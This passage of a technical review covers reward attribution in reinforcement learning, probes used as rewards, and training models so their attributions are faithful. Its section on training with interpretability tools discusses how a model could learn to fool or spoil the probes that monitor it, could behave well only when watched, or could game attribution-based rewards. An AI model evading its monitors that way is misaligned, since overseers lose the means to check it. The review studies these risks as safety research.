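They argue that a token marking the end of a response adds evidence that the response is complete, whereas a null token should only remove evidence. This fits what patching studies found about replacement values. A badly chosen replacement loses the whole gain, which suggests that the weights carry some information. Still, it's surprising that the weights add 3.2 points, because they change most rewards by less than 1%, and quadrupling η from 0.25 to 1 moved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Random weights of the same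 size would be an especially useful control.

P2T also did less well when another group, Hu and colleagues, applied it to general instructions. It performed about the same as GRPO, scoring 36.4% to GRPO's 37.4% on AlpacaEval and 29.7% to GRPO's 28.5% on Arena-Hard. This doesn't contradict the mathematics results, because their reward model rates whole responses instead of steps, but it suggests that the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

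### Causal checks

Only FlowTracer includes an intervention experiment. Before any reinforcement learning, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in each of the model's solutions to 500 school mathematics problems, then let the model continue.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

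A causal test on the model itself shows that high-flow tokens matter more to the answer. But the test blocks attention, which is also what the flow score is computed from, and it doesn't compare flow with a plain average of attention weights. Training then changes the model, and the paper doesn't report repeating the test afterwards.

For 100 batches, Hu and colleagues compared DATC's predicted advantage over GRPO with the advantage after a real update of the policy's weights, and found a rank correlation of 0.62. This shows that the prediction roughly holds even though tokens share the policy's weights. The check isn't causal, because both numbers use the same gradient of the reward model and neither involves rating a changed response. If the gradient is wrong about a token's effect on the reward, both numbers contain the error.

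Wu and colleagues define influence by an exact replacement but never compare their estimate with the result of that replacement. The comparison would be computationally feasible. Replacing 50 tokens in each of 200 responses takes 10,000 forward passes of the scorer, and a DATC training run already scores 16,000 responses.

So the training results support only the conclusion that the weights in DATC and FlowTracer contain information about where updates are useful. There is no evidence that attributions from any of the three gradient methods predict how the rating changes when the text changes.

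### What freezing the scorer fixes

Training can't shift a frozen judge's logits on a given response or make them less sensitive to a token, so its attributions for that response are as faithful after training as they were before.

Even when the judge is frozen, training changes the responses and can move them to a region where the judge's gradients are a poor guide to its behaviour. Suppose the judge awards one point for each source a response cites, up to three. Early in training, a typical response cites two sources. Each one raises the score, so gradient×input correctly gives each citation an attribution of 1. Later, the policy has learned to cite six. Six is past the cap, so the score's gradient is zero and every citation gets an attribution of zero, although removing all six would lower the score from 3 to 0. If nothing else affects the score, the softmax then spreads the reward evenly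 over the response, including filler.

Reinforcement learning tends to push responses into such regions because it raises the score until it can't go higher. The attributions may therefore be most accurate early in training, before the policy has learned which responses the judge scores highly.

Dividing the reward among tokens could also teach a policy to write text that attracts attribution without raising the total reward. In Grad2Reward, the judge's verdicts determine the total, but a token's return counts only the rewards from that token onwards. Suppose a response earns one point with or without its closing sentence, but the sentence receives 60% of the attribution when it is present. The return at the start of the sentence is then 0.6, so training may reinforce the sentence even though it added nothing to the total. DATC is less exposed to this problem because its weights change only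 the size of each update, while the direction depends on whether the whole response scored above average.

### Probes as rewards

Readings of a frozen model's internals can also serve as the reward itself. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes on hallucination, where a model states false things as facts. A probe reads information from a model's activations but doesn't measure what contributed to an output, so this work doesn't test attribution. An accurate probe can make a good reward even if the model never uses the information the probe reads.

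They worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company, with Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The prompts asked for long factual answers on subjects such as history, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, marked the factual claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated, and rated attempts to fix the false ones. Four probes learned to imitate these labels:

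- One finds the words that make up a factual claim.
- One estimates whether the claim is a hallucination.
- One rates retractions, in which the model withdraws a claim.
- One rates corrections, in which the model replaces it with another.

When the second probe flags a claim, the policy chooses in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes that response, and the third or fourth probe rates it from the copy's activations. The reward is this rating multiplied by two scores from the original model acting as judge, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Without these two scores, the policy could earn a high rating with unreadable or irrelevant text.

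According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the same work, training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. The same money would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

On 999 held-out prompts, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. This figure includes the probes running alongside the model and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each fix. Prasad and colleagues divide it into three parts:

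| Source of the reduction | Points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Fixes inserted into an answer improve what the model writes next | 35 |
| Fixes resolve the claims they address | 13 |

Only the first part is a change in what the model writes without help. The second and largest part owes much to the system's design. Inserted fixes already gave the original model a 24.9% reduction without reinforcement learning. The original model's total reduction in the same system was comparable to the 31% that the trained model achieved with the fixes kept out of the text. Reward training therefore contributed substantially, but much less than 58%.

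### Why the probes still worked

After training, the probes worked as well on the trained policy's activations as on the original model's, so a developer can run them on the deployed model without also hosting the frozen copy. Goodfire takes this result as evidence that training changes behaviour far more easily than it changes representations.

The experiment doesn't really test that claim. The reward depended on the policy's text and on how the frozen copy represented it. If the policy had changed its own representations without changing its text, its reward would have stayed the same. Nothing in training favoured such a change, so the result shows that the probes still worked after 360 steps of ordinary drift, but not what would have happened if the reward had come from the policy's own activations.

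Because the drift was small, a developer who trains with a frozen copy can still hope that the same probes remain usable on the new model. But the evidence comes from one model, one kind of error and one set of probes, and the training signal, including any mistakes in it, came from Gemini's labels. A company that wanted to reward honesty or harmlessness this way would have to repeat the test with probes for those traits.

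### The dispute over training on interpretability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, who write about the risks of advanced AI, oppose using interpretability tools in training because a model might learn to change what the tool reads while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Some researchers want to use these tools only to audit finished models, so that the audit remains an independent test.

Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, thinks that research on using model internals as rewards is worthwhile, though he doesn't know whether frontier developers should adopt the practice. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Most people accept this when the proxy is a rating of the model's behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why a proxy based on internals must be worse. Internals might also reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model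 acted well only because it knew it was being watched. The two kinds of proxy are also hard to separate, because a typical reward model is in effect a probe on the final residual stream, and developers have trained against reward models for years.

Nanda also draws two distinctions that the general debate tends to blur. The first is whether the tool stays fixed. Training against a fixed probe may spoil that probe, but a developer can probably train a new one afterwards. If the developer retrains the probe every hundred steps, the model is under pressure to become hard to probe at all. The second is whether gradients flow through the tool. Backpropagation computes exactly how the model's activations should change to alter the reading, while a reward only indicates which outputs did well. Nanda finds the reward less worrying, though he thinks it could still break the probe. Reinforcement learning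 might also do broader damage, because a change found by trial and error could affect many probes at once.

Nanda also expects the harm to later audits to depend on the purpose of the training, with less harm from training a model to write tidier code than from training it to be safe. He is more optimistic when the model has an easy alternative to defeating the tool, as in concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts from the activations during training.

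*Features as Rewards* is on the cautious side of the first two distinctions, because its probes were fixed, no gradient passed through them, and they read a frozen copy of the model. The method was useful and caused no visible damage, which is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it gives little evidence about the versions that worry critics most. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simply backpropagating through a probe spoils it, and presents the frozen copy as one of several modifications that have worked so far.

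The token-credit methods are less relevant to the dispute. Grad2Reward, P2T and DATC take gradients from a separate frozen model, so they put no direct pressure on the policy's internals. FlowTracer is more relevant because it appears to use the policy's own attention to decide which tokens to reinforce. Nobody has reported whether attention patterns remain as informative after this kind of training.

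An experiment could compare three groups of models trained on a probe's readings. In the first group, the probe would read a frozen copy of the model. In the other two, it would read the activations of the model being trained, with gradients passing through the probe only in the third group. The researchers would then test the original probe on all three groups, train new probes, and try unrelated tools.

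As a compromise, Goodfire suggests that developers use some interpretability tools for training and keep others for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, while a final audit can use slow, thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. The company says that this and its other proposed solutions are still hypothetical. It also points out that many tools rest on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so training on one could weaken another, supposedly independent tool.

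This separation is easy to arrange when the attributions come from a frozen judge. The developer can use gradient×embedding to divide the reward and keep token replacement for testing. Training never optimises the results of those replacements, and replacing a random sample of tokens is enough to estimate how often the attributions are wrong.

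## Training models so that their attributions are accurate

An attribution penalty pushes a model's attribution map towards a chosen target. An agreement loss instead trains the model so that its attributions match the effects of interventions, without specifying what the map should show. Suppose a feature has score s and removing it lowers the output by e. A penalty with a target of zero uses s², while an agreement loss uses (s − e)². The table applies both to the hospital marker on the chest X-rays.

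| Model | Score s | Effect e | Penalty s² | Agreement loss (s − e)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the marker, and the map shows it | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Uses the marker, but the map hides it | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.01 | 13.69 |
| Has mostly stopped using the marker | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The penalty is the same for the last two models, so it does not steer the optimiser toward the one that stopped using the marker. The agreement loss differs between them, but it is zero for the first model. Training for agreement therefore makes shortcuts visible but leaves them in place, so a developer still has to find and remove them.

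An optimiser can lower the agreement loss by correcting the attribution score or by changing what the model does. The methods below mostly change the model, making it simpler or less sensitive to some inputs until the attribution matches its behaviour.

### Explanation-based optimisation

The closest method to the agreement loss is explanation-based optimisation (ExpO), from Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. It is meant for explainers such as LIME, which approximate the model f around an input with a linear function g. The error of the explanation is

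E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²]

where x′ is a random point near the input. At each training step, ExpO draws several such points, computes the model's outputs, fits a linear function by least squares and adds the mean squared error of the fit to the task loss.

Suppose a model with one feature computes x², and the sampled points are 0, 1 and 2. The outputs are 0, 1 and 4, and the best-fitting line, 2x − 1/3, has a mean squared error of 0.22. A line fits a model that computes 100x with no error, although that model is far more sensitive to its input. The loss penalises the curvature that makes a linear explanation wrong.

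The computation grows with the cube of the number of features, so Plumb and colleagues also tried a version that varies one random feature at a time. On seven regression datasets, full ExpO lowered the error of LIME's explanations on test data by 28% to 97%, and the models predicted about as well as before or better. Explanations from MAPLE, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data, improved too.

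These tests changed each feature by about a tenth of its standard deviation, whereas training changed it by half. Attributions that are accurate for such small changes may be inaccurate when a feature is removed, as the earlier example of tanh(3x) shows.

Plumb and colleagues also ran a causal test that was not part of training. They asked people to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, with a new explanation after each change. The 54 participants whose data they kept needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which model's price changes better matched their expectations, 26 chose the ExpO model and 11 chose the ordinary one. The answers about expectations are probably the better evidence, because a model whose predicted price moves more with each change needs fewer steps even if its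 explanations are no more accurate.

### Saliency-guided training

Saliency-guided training uses larger changes. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, compute the gradient for each feature, replace the lowest-scoring features with random values, and minimise

task loss + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where x̃ is the altered input and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. In text, the preceding high-scoring word replaces each low-scoring one. Foreground-only training also teaches a model to do without part of its input, but there people supply the mask, and here the model's own gradient does.

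The loss penalizes one way of hiding a shortcut. If the X-ray classifier's output is flat around the marker's usual brightness, the marker's gradient is near zero, so the procedure is likely to replace the marker. The prediction then changes and the loss rises. But the loss has no useful derivative with respect to the ranking of the features, so it can't raise the marker's score and can only weaken the model's response to the replacement. The loss also checks only features with low scores, so it doesn't penalize a feature that has a large gradient but no real effect.

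The method avoids differentiating the gradient a second time, but it still takes much more compute than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Ismail and colleagues report that it took 124 epochs of 75 seconds each, compared with 118 epochs of 24 seconds for ordinary training, and used twice the memory.

They tested LSTM text classifiers by erasing words. On film reviews, the gradient's sufficiency (lower is better) improved from 0.042 to 0.013, and its comprehensiveness (higher is better) rose from 0.200 to 0.240. Sufficiency is close to the training objective, since both involve keeping the high-scoring words and dropping the rest. Comprehensiveness involves removing the high-scoring words, which training never did, so its gain is more convincing, though proportionally smaller. On two other datasets, comprehensiveness improved only slightly, and random words had better sufficiency than any gradient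 method, with or without the new training.

On artificial time series with known informative features, saliency-guided training raised precision for all six attribution methods in a convolutional network but lowered it for five of the six in a transformer. Gains on LSTMs may therefore not carry over to current language models.

### Distractor erasure tuning

Bhalla and colleagues fit a mask to each image instead of relying on the gradient's ranking. Their method, distractor erasure tuning (DiET), starts with a trained classifier and a copy of it. It first looks for a small mask that preserves the copy's prediction when a uniform colour covers everything outside the mask, by minimising

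size of mask + λ₁ · |f(x) − f(masked x)|

where f is the copy. It then rounds the mask so that each pixel is either in or out, and trains the copy to minimise

|f(x) − f(masked x)| + λ₂ · |f_original(x) − f(x)|

The second term keeps the copy's predictions close to the original's. The two steps alternate, and the masks shrink with each round. Like off-manifold robustness, this training makes the model insensitive to some changes, but here the changes consist of erasing whole regions.

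In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues added a faint patch of noise to chest X-rays of healthy patients. When they put the patch on the pneumonia images instead, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it relied on the patch alone. DiET's masks overlapped with the patch by 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The best competing method reached 0.53 and the plain gradient 0.02. Since moving the patch had already shown what the classifier used, the overlap measures faithfulness and not just plausibility.

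DiET also did best overall when Bhalla and colleagues covered the lowest-scoring pixels with the dataset's average colour and measured accuracy. That test closely resembles DiET's training, which uses colours scattered around the same average. DiET's maps still generally beat those from gradient methods when tested on the original classifier, which was not trained on covered images. That result is much better evidence that the maps describe something the original model uses.

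Tuning can nevertheless change what a model relies on without changing its predictions. Suppose the original classifier uses both the shadow on the lung and the marker, and either is enough. The smallest mask keeps only one of them, and DiET then trains the copy to predict without the other. The resulting map is accurate for the copy but omits evidence that the original uses. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem assumes that the data contain no such redundant evidence. It seems safer to deploy the tuned copy than to use it to explain the original.

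### IvRA and training on the test

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, put the erasure scores directly into the loss. Their method combines a transformer's attention into one score per token, using learned weights for features, heads and layers. If p is the probability of the model's prediction, two of its losses are

comprehensiveness loss = max(0, 1 − [log p(all tokens) − log p(top tokens removed)])

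sufficiency loss = max(0, 0.1 − [log p(top tokens only) − log p(all tokens)])

The first reaches zero when removing the top tokens lowers the probability enough, for example from 90% to 33%. The second reaches zero only when the model is about a tenth more confident in the fragment than in the whole text.

Both losses can reward odd behaviour. If a review contains "awful" and "terrible", a good classifier's confidence should stay high after "awful" is removed, but the comprehensiveness loss rewards a drop in confidence. The attribution then predicts the effect of removal more accurately, but only because training has made the classifier more fragile.

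On film reviews, IvRA scored 0.323 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.148 for integrated gradients and 0.115 for average attention. On sufficiency, where lower is better, it scored 0.040, compared with 0.130 for last-layer attention. The comparison favors IvRA because Xie and colleagues trained it on these same measures and did not train the other methods on them. Training with the comprehensiveness loss lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 93.1%, and training with the sufficiency loss lowered it to 95.2%.

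IvRA has two further losses. One trains the model to give explanations that a second model can use to learn to imitate it, and the other trains it to give similar explanations for similar inputs. When Xie and colleagues combined criteria, the model did worse on each than a model trained for that criterion alone. They also compared the scores with words that people had marked as evidence, which measures only plausibility. IvRA had not trained on these words. The version trained for comprehensiveness scored 0.62, below the 0.68 of average attention.

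### Making missing tokens familiar

Madsen et al. (2024) proposed masked fine-tuning, which replaces random tokens with a mask token while the model learns its task, so that masked inputs become familiar to the model.

The training makes the causal test more trustworthy without setting a target for any attribution. A developer can then use the test itself or check a faster method against it. Some methods will look worse after this training, as happened with the random search that Hase and colleagues tested.

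### Steerling-8B

The most ambitious attempt to build accurate attributions into a language model is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues built it at Guide Labs and also carried out the assessment described here. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict the change in a logit before anyone runs the intervention, to within a tolerance: |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
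- **Validity.** The intervention belongs to a family that the model has trained on.

If the scores predict that an intervention will lower a logit by 2.0 and it actually lowers it by 1.9, agreement holds within a tolerance of 0.2. Validity still fails if the intervention put the model in a state that training never covered. Madsen and colleagues add three requirements for a model to count as inherently interpretable: the scored variables must take part in the computation, their descriptions must be accurate, and together they must account for a stated share of the prediction.

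Steerling is a diffusion language model. It is trained to fill in randomly chosen tokens that have been replaced with a mask token, so the mask token becomes a learned baseline for missing information. The model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, and each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens in its block.

### The additive concept layer

After the last transformer layer, Steerling splits the hidden state h into concepts:

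h = Σ k_i K_i + Σ u_j U_j + ε

Here k_i is the activation of a named concept and K_i is its learned vector. Likewise, u_j and U_j are the activation and learned vector of an unnamed concept, which the model discovers in training, and ε is the remainder. The unembedding is linear, so concept i adds exactly k_i (K_i · W_y) to the logit of token y, where W_y is the token's unembedding direction. For example, if the concept "Italy" has an activation of 0.8 and K_i · W_y is 5 for the token "Rome", the concept adds 4 to the logit of "Rome". This is direct logit attribution applied to concepts instead of attention heads. A concept's direct effect is also its total effect because no later layer can compensate for it.

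The equation is exact because Madsen and colleagues define ε as whatever is left of h after subtracting the two sums. It would therefore hold for any concept vectors, even random ones. Setting k_i to zero has the predicted effect on the logit only if ε keeps its old value. If someone recomputes ε, it absorbs the change and the logit stays the same.

Training therefore has to determine what each concept represents. One loss trains the named concepts to match labels on the text, a second trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups. Dropout on the remainder, ε, makes the model sometimes predict without it. Removing ε entirely reduced capability too much, so Madsen and colleagues kept it.

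They measure how much the concepts matter with

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

where each term is a contribution to the logit. Steerling scored 0.876 before instruction training and 0.893 after it. Unnamed concepts count towards this figure, so it doesn't give the share that people can read. It can also be high when large contributions cancel. If the named concepts add 10, the unnamed ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the measure is 0.95, although the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2.

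### Whether the labels are right

An exact score for a concept is misleading if the variable behind it also encodes something else. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Changing that variable has the predicted effect, but it also changes the information about gender, which the label "sports" doesn't cover.

The labels come from Atlas, a system in which language models tag passages of text and reduce the tags to more than 33,000 concepts. People rated how well concept names fitted lists of characteristic words. They gave Atlas names an average of 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. These ratings are evidence that the Atlas names summarize the word lists well, but the study didn't involve Steerling's activations.

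A second check does involve the model. A language model judge scored how well each concept's name matches the tokens that its vector promotes most, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. No loss trained this match directly, so the score is meaningful evidence that many vectors point in sensible directions, but it can't rule out that a variable is also active for unrelated reasons. Instruction training raised the average slightly, to 3.81, but the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled, from 1.546 to 2.863 (lower is better).

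### Steering and token scores

Madsen and colleagues used steering as a causal test, which was not part of the first stage of training. They added a concept's vector to the hidden state over several layers and checked whether the concept appeared in the generated text. A language model judge rated the text for 72 random concepts from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence and on writing quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
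|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before the further training, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The decomposition was already exact, but only for changes inside the concept layer. A vector added before that layer passes through attention and MLPs, and the decomposition doesn't predict how they will change it.

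Madsen and colleagues attribute poor steering to the lack of concept-vector injections in pretraining. They added four short training phases that inject a concept's vector and reward the model for activating the concept and favouring its characteristic words. Steering improved and other abilities barely declined, but the model was now trained on the same intervention used to test it.

Steerling scores input tokens using integrated gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. If only one token moves along the path from the mask's embedding to its own, completeness makes its score equal to the exact effect of masking it, given enough steps. If all the tokens move together, only the sum of their scores has to match the effect of masking them all. The model trained only on the two ends of the path and not on the embeddings between them, although Madsen and colleagues argue that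 the path stays within states the model trained on.

None of Steerling's four interpretability metrics compares token scores with the effect of masking tokens. Because Steerling's training already includes masked tokens, this comparison would be an unusually clean test, and it would need only one extra forward pass per token.

### Scaling and benchmark performance

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept layer hurts performance more in larger models by training ordinary and diffusion language models with and without it, over three orders of magnitude of compute. Loss fell at least as quickly with compute when the layer was present. Part of that is an artefact, because the layer holds about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling, which puts small models at an unusually large disadvantage. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling,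 but its actual loss was 2.72.

All four interpretability metrics improved with compute: the error in predicting concept labels, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, the concepts' share of the logits, and the match between vectors and names. For Steerling, the curves predicted a share of 0.915 and a match of 3.87, slightly better than the actual 0.876 and 3.77. Overlap was lower than predicted. Three of the metrics closely follow training objectives, and none measures agreement with an intervention. The results therefore show that larger models learn the concept layer's targets better, but not that their attributions become more faithful.

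Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. Madsen and colleagues call the base model competitive for its compute, which is fair. But they didn't train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the layer rather than the data, the compute or the diffusion design.

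### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

Intervening on a model's activations can also shape training without any attribution in the loss. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers first use principal components or a sparse autoencoder to look for directions in the activations that represent an unwanted concept. They then remove those directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. After fine-tuning, the model runs with nothing removed.

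In one test, Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They reported a tenfold reduction in such answers, with no loss of performance on the training task. They tested the model without the ablation, so the result shows a lasting change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the same directions still measure the concept accurately after training.

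### Causal checks outside the training objective

The table lists the interventions that each method used in training and the causal evidence from outside it.

| Method | Intervention in training | Separate causal check |
|---|---|---|
| ExpO | small random changes to features | people changing features to reach a target price |
| Saliency-guided training | replacing low-scoring features | removing high-scoring features |
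| DiET | covering pixels outside the mask | maps tested on the original classifier |
| IvRA | removing or isolating top tokens | no clear check outside the trained criteria |
| Steerling-8B, concepts | injecting concept vectors, from the second stage | steering after the first stage, with mixed results |
| Steerling-8B, tokens | masking random tokens | no comparison of scores with masking among its metrics |
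| Concept ablation fine-tuning | removing concept directions | behaviour without the ablation, but no test of an attribution |
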